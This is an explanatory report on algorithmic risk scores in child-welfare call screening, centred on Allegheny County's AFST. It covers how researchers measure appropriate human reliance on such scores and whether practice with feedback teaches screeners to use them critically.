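# Does practice with feedback teach screeners when to rely on an algorithmic risk score?

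## What is a screening risk score, and what does it mean to rely on it well?

A screening risk score is a number, computed from recorded data, that ranks cases by, or estimates, the chance of some future event. An agency shows it to the person who decides which cases get further attention. Judges see such scores when they decide whom to hold before trial, and loan officers see them when they decide whom to lend to. In American child welfare, the scores go to hotline screeners, who take reports that a child may be abused or neglected. The screener either sends a report on for investigation (screens it in) or closes it without one (screens it out). Agencies across the country field over 4.1 million such calls a year, according to *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* (2019). *The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an audit by the American Civil Liberties Union, reports that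 by 2021 agencies in at least 11 states were using predictive tools somewhere in this work.

These agencies generally leave the decision with the screener. The screener's judgment and the score are based on partly different information, so using both could work better than using either alone, but only if the screener can tell when to follow the score and when to set it aside. Researchers have only begun to test whether people can learn this from practice. Much of the research on child welfare concerns one tool, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST), which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since August 2016. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh.

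### One report, from the call to the decision

Suppose a teacher calls about a pupil who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed. According to *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), the call goes either to a state hotline, whose staff write down the details and forward them, or to the county's own call-screening staff.

State law then limits what the screener may decide. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that the county must investigate every allegation that meets the statutory definition of abuse. Reports that mainly allege neglect, which Pennsylvania files under "General Protective Services", are the ones a screener may close, and they make up the large majority. The teacher's report belongs here. (Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan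 built the tool under contract to the county. That matters for their verdict on its effects, less for their account of the procedure, which largely agrees with what the county and the ACLU describe.)

The screener questions the caller, adds any other members of the household, and looks everyone up in the county's Data Warehouse, which holds past child-protection cases and records from the courts, the jail and other county services. Before August 2016, screeners had only this information and little guidance on how to weigh the records, and the county could not check whether anyone had read them. An older page from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners in those years closed 27 percent of the highest-risk cases and sent 48 percent of the lowest-risk ones for investigation. That comparison used the model's own estimate of risk, so the figures show how far staff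 and the model disagreed but do not by themselves prove that staff were wrong.

Now the screener also runs the AFST. What appears depends on the result. In a research summary of April 2024 the Allegheny County Department of Human Services gives these rules:

| Highest score in the household | Children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | at least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | screen in |
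| 1 to 12 | all aged 7 or over | "Low-risk protocol", no number | screen out |
| Anything else | | the number, from 1 to 20 | none |

A default is only the option the software has already selected. The screener needs a supervisor's explicit approval to close a high-risk report, but no special approval to send a low-risk one for investigation. Supervisors review all recommendations, and the county notes that they regularly override the defaults. The unit makes more than 80 of these decisions a day. If the teacher's report goes forward, an investigator who never sees the score visits the home and has 60 days to finish the investigation.

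The tool is probably still in use, since the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page described it in the present tense at the end of October 2026. The county's analytics site lists only Version 1, from August 2016, and Version 2, from December 2018. Rittenhouse and colleagues, whose paper was accepted in May 2026, call Version 3 the most recent and date it from July 2019. The ACLU auditors, who received model weights from the county in July 2021, took the model then in use to be a revision of Version 2 and describe Version 3 as in use by 2023. The current version is therefore probably Version 3, though its start date is uncertain. The cut-offs for the two protocols have also changed. These changes are a reason for care with any study of how screeners behaved in the tool's first years, when they used a different model and, before 2018, had no low-risk protocol.

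### What the number predicts and what it leaves out

For each child in the household, the model estimates the probability that a court will order the child's removal from home within two years, if the county screens the report in. Removal is an imperfect proxy for serious harm, which is what the county cares about. When the Associated Press (2017) asked about the first version, Erin Dalton, then a deputy director at the department, acknowledged, "There's not a perfect predictor to predict for that." That version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The county later dropped this second target because a high score on it could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

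The county's current public page describes the score more loosely, as the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. A screener who takes that wording literally could read a low score as a sign that the child is safe. A low score supports only the narrower conclusion that courts seldom ordered a removal among investigated families with similar records. The condition "if the county screens the report in" also matters because, as *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness* notes, an investigation can itself change what happens to the family.

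*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) explains that the screener has both the caller's account and the administrative records, while the score summarizes only the records. The county meant the score to help most when the call gives little information or is inconclusive, since nobody can work through hundreds of data fields for every family. But when a teacher calls about a pupil, the score doesn't reflect how the child looked that morning or what the child said about the weekend. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) examined transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that one reason they gave for departing from a score was its lack of contextual knowledge.

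The scale from 1 to 20 is also easy to misread because it is a ranking. According to the ACLU audit, each step covers five percent of the children in a set of referrals from 2010 to 2014, so a 20 means that a child's estimated probability falls in the top five percent of that set. Children with the top score are removed less than half the time, so a 20 does not mean that removal is nearly certain.

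The screener also sees one result for the whole household, based on its highest-scoring child. The auditors describe a hypothetical family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, who score 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The report is about the five-year-old, but the screener sees "high-risk protocol" because of the fifteen-year-old's score and cannot tell from the display which child produced that result.

### Reliance, and two meanings of "calibrated"

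Reliance is the degree to which a person's decision follows the score. It is a behaviour, so it differs from trust, which is an attitude. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that some screeners, when interviewed, described pressure to follow the tool or reluctance to do the extra work that disagreeing with it required. A screener in that position may rely heavily on a score without trusting it much.

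Over-reliance means following the score when one should not. For example, a neighbour might report, with dates and times, that a couple leave their toddler alone overnight. The family moved to the county last month, so the records are nearly empty and the score is only 4. The screener closes the report because of the low score. But the score is low because there are so few records, and the model lacks the kind of evidence the neighbour gave.

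Under-reliance is the opposite failure. A school nurse leaves a short, vague message about a child who seems neglected, and no one can reach her for more detail. The records show two earlier foster care placements and a parent's recent jail stay, and the score is 17. The screener closes the report because the message sounded mild. The county built the tool for cases like this, where the records contain much more information than the message.

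Relying on a risk score appropriately means following it when that is the better choice and departing from it when it is not. The outcome of a case does not by itself show whether a screener did this. A screener can weigh everything sensibly, close a report, and learn a year later that a court has removed the child. Another can ignore the score for a poor reason and still get a good outcome. Researchers have proposed several formulas that try to separate good judgement from luck, but the formulas do not all agree. A decision that matches the score also does not prove that the screener relied on it, since the screener might have made the same choice without it.

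Writers on this subject often call the same ideal "calibrated reliance", a confusing term because "calibrated" already has a meaning for scores. A score is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 children a 30 percent chance of removal and courts later remove about 30 of them, the score is calibrated for that group. The AFST gives a number from 1 to 20, not a probability, so a screener cannot check its calibration without further information. A similar tool in another county provides some of that information. Its display, reproduced in *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, includes a chart of how often children at each score level enter foster care within two years.

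Calibrated reliance means that a screener relies on the score more where it is likely to be right and less where it is not. A calibrated score does not guarantee this. In the group of 100, the score does not distinguish the 30 children from the other 70, but a screener who has heard the calls might be able to separate some of them. If the screener treats all 100 alike, they are relying poorly on a calibrated score. A screener can also rely well on a badly calibrated score if they know it overestimates risk for families with long county records and discount it for those families. "Appropriate reliance" is therefore a safer term than "calibrated reliance."

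### Why practise, and with what feedback

People usually learn how far to trust advice by seeing how it turns out, but screeners rarely get to see this. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, Allegheny's screeners do not find out what happened to the families they sent for investigation or to those they screened out, except in very rare cases where a child died or nearly died. Those cases are a poor sample to learn from. Even if the county reported every outcome to screeners, the event that the score predicts can take two years to occur, and by then the screener has handled a great many other reports. When a report is closed without an investigation, nobody can observe what would have happened if the family had been investigated.

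Practice on old cases avoids the delay. A trainer can show a trainee reports from years ago, each with its score, and ask for a decision on each one. A trainee could get through dozens in a day, and the county's archive already records what followed. Whoever designs the training chooses what the trainee is told after each decision. Suppose a trainee screens out a practice case with a score of 16.

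With *practice alone*, the trainee moves on to the next case without feedback on the last one. The trainee may still learn, for example, which kinds of family history go with high scores, or how often a high score accompanies an unremarkable call.

*Outcome feedback* adds what happened in the case, for example that a court removed the child seven months later. A *summary of accuracy* pools such results over a block of cases. It might show that the trainee's decisions matched the recorded outcome in 12 of 20 cases and the score's in 14. This shows whether the trainee or the score does better overall, but gives little guidance on when to override the score.

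*Comparison with experienced workers* uses veteran screeners' decisions as the standard. The trainee might learn that four of five veterans sent the same report for investigation, and perhaps why. This feedback doesn't require a known outcome, but it can be no better than the veterans' judgement.

Finally, the trainer can offer an *explanation of the tool's errors*, which describes where the tool tends to go wrong. In December 2023, MIT News described a system of this type that trains people to decide, with an AI's help, whether a photograph shows traffic lights. The system searches for conditions in which people should disregard the AI's answer, such as a highway at night, and trainees practise on examples of each. Those who get an example wrong see the correct answer and how accurate people and the AI are on similar images, so the system combines several kinds of feedback.

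Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) argue in the abstract of *Training Towards Critical Use* that earlier research on training concentrated on tasks with a ground truth, a recorded answer that fits both what the AI predicts and what the person is trying to achieve. Deciding whether a photograph shows a traffic light is such a task, but screening is not. In social work, criminal justice and health care, what the AI predicts often differs from what the person is trying to achieve. A screener may rightly send a report for investigation because a child needs help this week, even if no court would ever order a removal, but feedback based on removals would mark that decision as a mistake. The researchers propose teaching "critical use" instead, which means judging the score against knowledge that the person has and the model lacks.

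The county screened in 35,416 of the 79,725 neglect reports from 2010 to 2019 that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed. Nobody knows whether investigating the other 44,000 or so would have led to a removal, so a trainer who wants to give outcome feedback must either leave those cases out or substitute something else for the outcome.

Allegheny County has shown interest in training screeners through both explanation and feedback. The future tasks listed in its 2024 summary include an onboarding module on how the AFST works and tailored feedback to screeners on which kinds of override improve or weaken performance. Before giving that feedback, the county would have to decide what counts as an improvement.

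## How can one tell whether reliance has become more appropriate?

After its screeners work through a set of practice cases, an agency can count how often they follow the score or how often their decisions are right, but neither count alone shows whether they now use the score better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which deals mainly with language models, distinguishes measures of how far people follow a machine's advice from measures of whether they follow it when they should.

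### How closely people follow a score

The simplest descriptive measure is the agreement rate:

agreement rate = decisions that match the tool's ÷ all decisions

To measure reliance, a researcher first has to turn the risk score into a yes-or-no recommendation. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms* (2022), Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested within three years, and set the cutoff at a probability of 50 percent. Under that rule, defendants at 48 percent and at 5 percent both count as "no rearrest", although a person who predicts rearrest at 48 percent has hardly departed from the model. The AFST is harder to convert because a score of 14 comes with no default, so a researcher would have to decide whether to count it as a recommendation at all.

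The agreement rate also includes cases in which the person would have made the same decision without the tool. To remove those, researchers ask for a decision before showing the score and again afterwards, and then calculate a switch rate:

switch rate = decisions changed to match the tool's ÷ cases in which the first decision differed from the tool's

When people estimate probabilities, a finer measure is available, usually called influence:

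influence = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (score − initial estimate)

If a loan officer puts the chance of default at 30 percent, sees a score of 60 percent and revises the estimate to 45 percent, the score's influence is 15 ÷ 30, or 0.5. The influence is 0 if the officer keeps the original estimate and 1 if the officer adopts the score. Psychologists call a nearly identical quantity "weight of advice".

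The formula can give extreme values that mean very little when the initial estimate is close to the score. For example, an officer who starts at 58 percent, sees a score of 60 and settles on 50 gets an influence of −4. Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, therefore dropped every case in which the gap was under five percentage points, while Fogliato and colleagues used each participant's median influence. Some of Green and Chen's participants saw the score straight away and so had no initial estimate. Green and Chen substituted the average estimate of other people who judged the same case without the score. That is reasonable for comparing groups, but for any one person it mixes the effect of the score with that person's ordinary disagreement with the others.

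### A hundred cases

Training that makes people more suspicious of a tool will tend to lower all of these figures. In one arm of their experiment, for example, Fogliato and colleagues found an agreement rate of 0.76 among people who had practised without learning the outcomes and 0.66 among those who had learned them. Whether the second group had become better at using the model depends on which recommendations they stopped following.

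Take 100 yes-or-no cases in which the tool is right 70 times. One training course warns people in general terms that the tool makes mistakes. Another teaches them to sort the cases where it does well from the cases where it does badly. The results might look like this:

| | Follows the tool when it is right (70 cases) | Follows the tool when it is wrong (30 cases) | Agreement rate | Correct decisions |
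|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 63 | 21 | 84% | 72 |
| After the warning course | 50 | 14 | 64% | 66 |
| After the sorting course | 60 | 12 | 72% | 78 |

Because there are only two possible answers, overriding a wrong recommendation always gives the right one. Before training, the person therefore gets 72 cases right, 63 by following the tool and 9 by overriding it. After the warning course, the person overrides 7 more of the tool's mistakes but also rejects 13 more of its good recommendations. After the sorting course, the person overrides 9 more mistakes and rejects only 3 more good recommendations. The warning course thus leaves people with fewer right answers than no training, even though the agreement rate alone would make it look like the stronger cure for over-reliance.

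*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows how loosely agreement with a tool is tied to accuracy. If a tool is right two thirds of the time and people follow it two thirds of the time, their accuracy can lie anywhere from 33.3 to 100 percent. The same arithmetic applies here. At an agreement rate of 84 percent, a person must be following at least 14 of the tool's 30 mistakes, so the number of correct decisions can range only from 54 to 86. At 64 percent, the range widens in both directions, to between 34 and 94.

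### Scoring the estimates themselves

Counting correct decisions is a crude measure when people give probabilities. The usual alternative is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are normally better, but Green and Chen subtract the score from 1 so that higher is better. If a borrower repays, a forecast of 0 percent risk scores 1 in their version, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.75, and a forecast of 100 percent scores 0.

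The squaring rewards people for reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks a borrower has a 30 percent chance of default can expect 0.79 for reporting 30 percent and 0.70 for reporting zero.

To compare ways of presenting a score, Green and Chen calculated a gain, relative to the tool's own performance:

gain = (group's average − unaided group's average) ÷ (tool's average − unaided group's average)

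In their pretrial experiment, people estimated whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial. People without the tool averaged 0.750, and the tool itself averaged 0.803. People who saw the tool's prediction averaged 0.774, closing a little under half of that distance (a gain of 0.46). Those who committed to an estimate before seeing the prediction, and then revised it, reached a gain of 0.60. Measuring the switch rate requires this two-step procedure, so performance may be better in a trial that uses it than in an office where screeners decide once, with the score already on the screen.

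Gain has a drawback as a measure of training, because a person who copies every score gets a gain of 1 without learning when to depart from the score. In Green and Chen's data, the groups that matched the tool's prediction more often also tended to have higher gain. A rise in gain may therefore mean only that people defer more, which can improve accuracy but isn't the skill that screeners are supposed to bring.

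### Grading reliance by the outcome

Other measures are meant to capture that skill by looking only at cases where the person and the tool initially disagreed. Suppose the person in the hundred-case example had first decided every case alone and had matched the tool in 60 cases, 50 where the tool was right and 10 where it was wrong. Suppose also that the person never abandons a decision the tool supports. Then 60 of the 84 agreements before training had nothing to do with the tool, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from such cases.

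That leaves 40 disagreements. The tool is right in 20 of them and the person in the other 20. Before training, the person switches in 24, a switch rate of 60 percent, and the disagreements divide into four groups:

| | Person switches to the tool's answer | Person keeps the first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tool right, person wrong | 13 (correct reliance on the tool) | 7 (under-reliance) |
| Tool wrong, person right | 11 (over-reliance) | 9 (correct self-reliance) |

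Researchers summarise each row with a ratio. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, use these two:

relative AI reliance = correct reliance on the tool ÷ (correct reliance on the tool + under-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance ÷ (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

For the untrained person, relative AI reliance is 0.65 and relative self-reliance is 0.45. After the warning course, relative self-reliance rises to 0.80, but relative AI reliance falls to zero because the person no longer accepts any corrections from the tool. After the sorting course, relative AI reliance is 0.90 and relative self-reliance is 0.50. Either ratio is misleading without the other, since the warning course would look like a success on relative self-reliance alone. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports the same information as error rates, which for the untrained person are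 0.55 for over-reliance and 0.35 for under-reliance.

### Two identical borrowers

These ratios are all based on how the case turned out. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, call this outcome-graded reliance and object to it using the example of two loan applications. The applicants' details are identical, and the tool predicts that neither is likely to default. One repays and the other defaults. By this definition, a loan officer who followed the tool both times relied on it appropriately in the first case and over-relied in the second, even though the officer could not have told the two apart when deciding.

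Fok and Weld prefer a strategy-based definition: reliance is appropriate if the person follows the tool where it is expected to do better than the person would, and not otherwise. Under this definition, reliance is either appropriate for both borrowers or inappropriate for both.

The difference can be large. Imagine ten such borrowers, each with a 30 percent chance of default, of whom three do default. The officer would have refused all ten, but the tool predicts repayment and the officer switches to the tool's prediction every time. The tool is wrong in three cases and the officer follows it in all three, so the over-reliance rate is 100 percent. Yet the officer is right about seven of the ten borrowers, and no one with the same information could expect to do better.

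Outcome-based rates are still useful for comparing trained and untrained people in a large randomized trial, because bad luck affects both groups about equally. But the rates don't show how well a person could have done, and researchers who interpret them as if zero over-reliance were attainable will find fault with sensible behaviour.

One of Green and Chen's tests has this weakness. They checked whether the score influenced people more in the cases where its prediction proved more accurate, and found such a relation in only one of ten combinations of setting and presentation. But a prediction of 30 percent is rated 0.91 for accuracy if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the same borrower defaults, and participants in the loan experiment saw only the seven facts that the model had used. A person could therefore reasonably have given the score the same weight every time, and would then have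 shown no relation. It is harder to justify the results in three combinations, all in the pretrial setting, where people relied on the score less when it was more accurate.

Fok and Weld themselves raise a difficulty with the strategy-based definition, which is deciding what information the expectation should be based on. If people considered only past accuracy, they would always follow whichever party, person or tool, has the better record, and the pair could never beat that party. The pair can do better if people also consider the features of the case, as experienced photographers do when they override automatic exposure in snow because they know that it errs there. The tool's own recommendation can help too. If a tool seldom gives false alarms, people can safely accept its high scores and scrutinize the low ones. A screener who has heard a long, detailed call and a researcher who has only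 the database may form different expectations about the same report without either being mistaken.

Good reliance also does not guarantee good decisions. Fok and Weld imagine two people sorting images into 1,000 classes with a tool that is right only 10 percent of the time, but whose answers they can check perfectly. Both follow the tool when it is right and otherwise decide alone. This raises one person's accuracy from 80 to 82 percent and the other's from 50 to 55 percent. Their reliance is equally good by the outcome-based standard. Fok and Weld therefore prefer to judge a team by its overall performance.

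### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) turns the strategy-based idea into a calculation. A contradiction in earlier work prompted the paper. When people with a tool do worse than the tool alone, they seem to rely on it too little. But when researchers sort the errors by outcome, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting the tool's mistakes, which suggests people rely on it too much.

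The framework treats the person's own first decision and the tool's recommendation as two advisers who sometimes disagree. The reliance level is the probability of choosing the tool's recommendation when they do. Guo and colleagues then compare four levels of performance:

- The *baseline* is what one would achieve by always following the same adviser, whichever is better.
- The *benchmark* is what an ideal chooser would achieve, one who draws every correct inference from the case and from both recommendations.
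- The *constrained benchmark* is what that ideal chooser would achieve if forced to pick the tool exactly as often as the real person does.
- The last is the person's actual performance.

The gap between benchmark and baseline is the most that combining the two advisers could add. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for two kinds of loss:

reliance loss = (benchmark − constrained benchmark) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

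discrimination loss = (constrained benchmark − actual performance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

Reliance loss comes from following the tool too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the 40 disagreements among the hundred cases fall into two kinds that a careful person could recognise. In 20 of them, the family has a long record and the caller knows little, and the tool is right in 18. In the other 20, the family is new to the county and the caller gives plenty of detail, and the tool is right in only 2. Always following the same adviser, whether the tool or the person, yields 70 correct decisions. The ideal chooser follows the tool for families with long records and the person for newcomers, and gets 36 of the 40 disagreements right. With the 50 cases in which both advisers were right, that makes 86 correct decisions. The unit is the difference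 between 86 and 70, which is 16 decisions.

Before training, the person picks the tool in 24 disagreements. An ideal chooser held to 24 would use 20 of them on the families with long records and have to waste 4 on newcomers, for an average of 82.8 correct decisions. The person got 72. The same steps give the other rows:

| | Reliance level | Constrained benchmark | Actual | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
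|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 82.8 | 72 | 0.20 | 0.675 |
| After the warning course | 10% | 73.2 | 66 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| After the sorting course | 30% | 79.6 | 78 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

The ideal chooser picks the tool in half of the disagreements. By the framework's definitions, the untrained person over-relies slightly, and the graduate of the sorting course under-relies by a wider margin. The graduate still makes six more correct decisions than the untrained person because the graduate has learned to tell the two kinds of case apart. The graduate now needs encouragement to follow the tool more often for families with long records, and more warnings would do harm.

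The framework can measure performance with any payoff function, not only a count of correct decisions. An agency could, for example, treat a missed case of abuse as five or ten times worse than a needless investigation. That weighting would change the best level of reliance, and the agency would have to justify it.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and the tool was so much better than they were that even an ideal chooser would have gained almost nothing by consulting them. The experiment could therefore hardly have shown people and tool doing better together. In another, people answered law-school admission questions with a tool about as accurate as themselves. The original researchers had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the tool. The reanalysis confirmed that people followed it somewhat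 too often, but this explained very little of their loss in performance, nearly all of which came from following it on the wrong questions.

The remaining experiment was about the risk of rearrest. Participants who estimated the risk before seeing the model's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw the prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. So the two-step procedure brought people closer to the right overall amount of reliance without making them better at choosing when to rely.

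This measure is the most useful for judging training because it separates two failures that call for different lessons. Someone with a high reliance loss may only need to be told how accurate the tool is. Practice on contrasting cases suits discrimination loss better, although Guo and colleagues warn that trying to reduce one loss will probably affect the other.

The framework also has limits. It applies only when the person ends up with one adviser's answer or the other's, so it doesn't fit an officer who moves from 30 to 45 percent. It requires a record of what the person would have decided alone. And the benchmark is hard to estimate when every case is different. For their main results, Guo and colleagues let the ideal chooser learn from the same cases on which they then scored it, which is close to giving it the outcomes in advance. Its score can therefore include some of the luck that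 the strategy-based definition was meant to exclude, and failures to tell cases apart may look larger than they are. A coarser calculation that grouped similar cases supported the same conclusions.

### What researchers actually report

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, selected from 729 search results. They found no consensus on which measures to use. Sixteen experiments reported plain accuracy, thirteen over-reliance, ten relative AI reliance and nine relative self-reliance, while eight reported each of under-reliance, the agreement rate and the switch rate. The review excluded experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so its counts understate how common those measures are in the field.

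The reviewers sort the experiments by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten take a "traditional" view, which is based only on whether the final decision follows correct advice and rejects incorrect advice. Ten take an "appropriateness" view, which uses the two ratios above and goes back to a 2023 paper by Schemmer and colleagues. The other two take a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's influence on the person was good or harmful. These views can classify the same case differently. When a person and a tool both start out wrong and the person stays wrong, the case is over-reliance under the traditional view, unclassified under the appropriateness view, and "detrimental reliance" under the dominance view.

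Measures with the same name can even have different formulas. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as harmful switches divided by all initial disagreements. *Adjust for Trust* divides them only by the disagreements in which the tool was wrong. For the untrained person in the hundred cases, the first formula gives 11 ÷ 40, or about 0.28, and the second gives 0.55. Comparing over-reliance figures from different experiments therefore requires checking the denominators first. The review's appendix also inverts the formula for weight of advice, so the officer who moved from 30 to 45 percent would get 2 instead of 0.5.

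Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices. The tasks included maze solving, loan approval and predicting rearrest, but not child welfare screening. A study of practice needs to measure how reliance changes as people gain experience with a tool, but the reviewers note that researchers have seldom tracked this.

### When the record is not what the screener is judging

Every calculation so far requires knowing which decisions were right. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that such measures can be calculated only after outcomes are known, and that they leave open whether the tool predicts the right thing.

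Guerdan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Ground(less) Truth*, distinguish the outcome that a person cares about, which may not appear in any database, from the recorded proxy that the model predicts. In child welfare the proxy is removal by a court, and nobody knows what an investigation would have led to for the reports that screeners closed. Even where the outcome is known, it can make a good decision look bad. If an investigation leads to help that keeps a family together, the record shows no removal, so the decision to investigate looks needless. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) adds that screeners may be trying to reduce both immediate danger and long-term neglect, while a model may target only one of these.

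Experiments on rearrest and lending avoid the problem of missing outcomes by excluding people whose outcomes are unknown. Green and Chen used only defendants whom courts had released and loans that the lender had granted. Fogliato and colleagues, aware that rearrest is a biased record of crime, asked participants to predict rearrest itself. Every prediction can then be scored, but a judge deciding what to do with a defendant has to consider more than the likelihood of rearrest.

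Guerdan and colleagues recommend a thought experiment, the "oracle test", that shows how much the choice of outcome matters. The test is to consider what worries would remain if a tool predicted removals perfectly. If removal is the standard, every disagreement with such a tool counts as an error, and the ideal screener would always follow it, even when a child needed help of another kind.

Researchers can depend less on one proxy by checking decisions against several, such as substantiated allegations, repeat referrals and hospital admissions. Improvement on all of them would be more convincing than improvement on removals alone. But these are also proxies, and decisions may improve on some and worsen on others.

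Suppose the hundred cases are child welfare reports, "right" has meant "in line with later removals", and the outcome is somehow known for every report. Suppose also that, among the 70 reports on which the tool was right, there were 15 that it recommended closing and that led to no removal, but in which the child badly needed help that only an investigation would have brought. Graduates of the warning course, who are suspicious of the tool, send all 15 for investigation. Graduates of the sorting course, who have learned to predict removals, send 2. Judged by the removal records, the warning course yields 66 good decisions and the sorting course 78. Judged by what screeners are there to do, the warning course yields 81 and the sorting course 67. Nothing in the removal records distinguishes the 15 reports from the other 55, so someone would have to read the reports and weigh the screener's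 reasons, as the standard of critical use requires.

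## What happened when novices practised child maltreatment screening with a score?

In 2023, Kawakami and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and the Toyota Research Institute ran a randomized online experiment to test whether novices can learn to use a model's predictions through practice. The novices got quick, low-stakes practice at screening child maltreatment cases with an AI model's help. They came to disagree with the model in patterns that resembled those of experienced workers. The researchers reported disagreement rather than accuracy because they assessed whether novices used the model critically instead of marking their decisions right or wrong.

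### A standard for the reasoning

Critical use means weighing the score against knowledge that isn't built into the model, so it describes how a screener reaches a decision, not how the case turns out.

Suppose a grandmother reports that her daughter lost her job last month and now disappears for two days at a time, leaving a six-year-old in the care of a ten-year-old. The county has few records on the family, and the score is 5. One screener sends the report for investigation because the trouble began too recently for the records to show it. Another sends it because they send every report from a relative. Their decisions would count the same in an agreement rate or a comparison with later removal records, but only the first screener has used the score critically.

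A screener can also use a score critically and agree with it. If the score were 17, the first screener might compare the grandmother's account with the family's history, find that both support the score, and follow it for that reason.

Fok and Weld's strategy-based definition of appropriate reliance also disregards luck. But it depends on whether one could expect the tool to do better than the person, which requires some outcome to measure against. Critical use doesn't need an outcome, so a trainer can apply it even to reports that screeners closed. There is no formula for it, however, so somebody has to read the screener's reasons and judge them.

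Whoever grades a screener's reasoning must ask both whether the screener knew something the model didn't and whether that knowledge bears on the child's safety. Much of what only the screener knows is irrelevant to the child's safety, such as the caller's unpleasant voice or the bad reputation of the family's street. A screener who lets such things outweigh a score of 18 has decided badly, even though the model lacked that information. Two careful graders could disagree about which information is relevant.

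A screener can also easily count the same fact twice. If the grandmother adds that the children's father went to jail in the spring, the screener may conclude that the risk is higher than the score. But if the model uses jail records, the score may already reflect the jail stay. Screeners need to know roughly what went into a score to use it critically.

### Designing the practice

In *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2022) reported that screeners in Allegheny County had few or no opportunities to learn how the county's risk model, the AFST, worked or how to work with it. Screeners concentrated on a child's immediate safety, while the model predicted events much further off. The county had meant the two to complement each other, but screeners weren't sure how to combine them.

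This short workshop paper sets out how Kawakami and colleagues thought training should be designed. All nine researchers who later published the experiment worked on it. They began by criticising research on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people, because it often aims to tell people something about a system instantly and with minimal effort from them. They argued that people may acquire some abilities better through longer study or through deliberate practice with feedback.

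The researchers borrowed a method from education called backward design. The designer first decides what learners should be able to do, then what observable behaviour would show that they can do it, and finally plans the lessons. One of the objectives for screeners was to recognise when a model is likely to be more or less reliable. To find measures for such objectives, the researchers suggested asking workers what they would do differently if the training had succeeded.

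The paper includes sketches of two exercises. In one, workers practise on real historical cases, combining their own judgement with the model's prediction, and get immediate feedback. In the other, workers guess the score the model will give and then learn how close they were.

The guessing exercise avoids the problem of ground truth because the right answer is the score itself. It teaches people to predict the score, which is different from knowing when to believe it but can help with that. If a call sounds routine and a screener who guesses well expects a 6, a score of 17 suggests that the records contain something the caller didn't mention. The screener then has a reason to check them before deciding.

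Feedback on the simulated decisions is harder to design because someone must choose the standard for judging them. Kawakami and colleagues objected that existing measures of how well workers perform with such tools use the tool's own predictive target, as if workers should learn to act as the system would. They wanted workers to help design other measures, closer to the workers' own aims or to a mix of those and the system's.

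The researchers had drawn the objectives from their earlier research with social workers, but they had not yet held the design sessions, and workers had not yet revised the exercises. The team did not plan to develop or deploy finished training for the AFST, and expected the sessions to show a need for fundamentally different kinds of tool. That is a serious reservation about training as a remedy. The score predicts what will happen over the next two years, so practice cannot teach a screener to tell from it whether a child is in danger tonight.

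### The change in disagreement

The practice in the 2023 experiment was broadly like that in the first sketch, with simulated decisions that did not affect any real family. Kawakami and colleagues attribute the change in the novices' disagreement to this practice.

In their abstract, Kawakami and colleagues report the result only in words. They don't give the number of participants or cases, the rates of disagreement, the statistical tests, or what each randomized group received. Readers would need to look for those details in the full paper, which was published in the proceedings of a 2023 conference. The abstract shows what kind of change they found, but not how large or certain it was.

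It also leaves open whether novices came to disagree with the model more or less often. To resemble experienced workers, they would have had to disagree more often if they began by accepting nearly every prediction, and less often if they began by distrusting the model. An agency would want to know which happened, because practice that corrects excessive deference might do little for people who ignore the score, or might make them worse.

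### The reasons novices gave

Kawakami and colleagues also examined participants' written explanations of their decisions. They found that participants used the case narratives, which the model did not have, to learn when to rely on its predictions.

Novices' explanations are more direct evidence of critical use than their pattern of disagreement with the score, since people could disagree in a similar pattern without reasoning about what the score leaves out. For example, a report with a low score might include a teacher's description of a child's condition that morning. A novice who writes "the score is low, but it can't take account of what the teacher saw" has identified a specific gap in the model's information. A novice who writes "this sounds serious to me" gives no sign of having considered what the score includes, but may make the same decision from the same narrative, so a count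 of decisions wouldn't distinguish the two.

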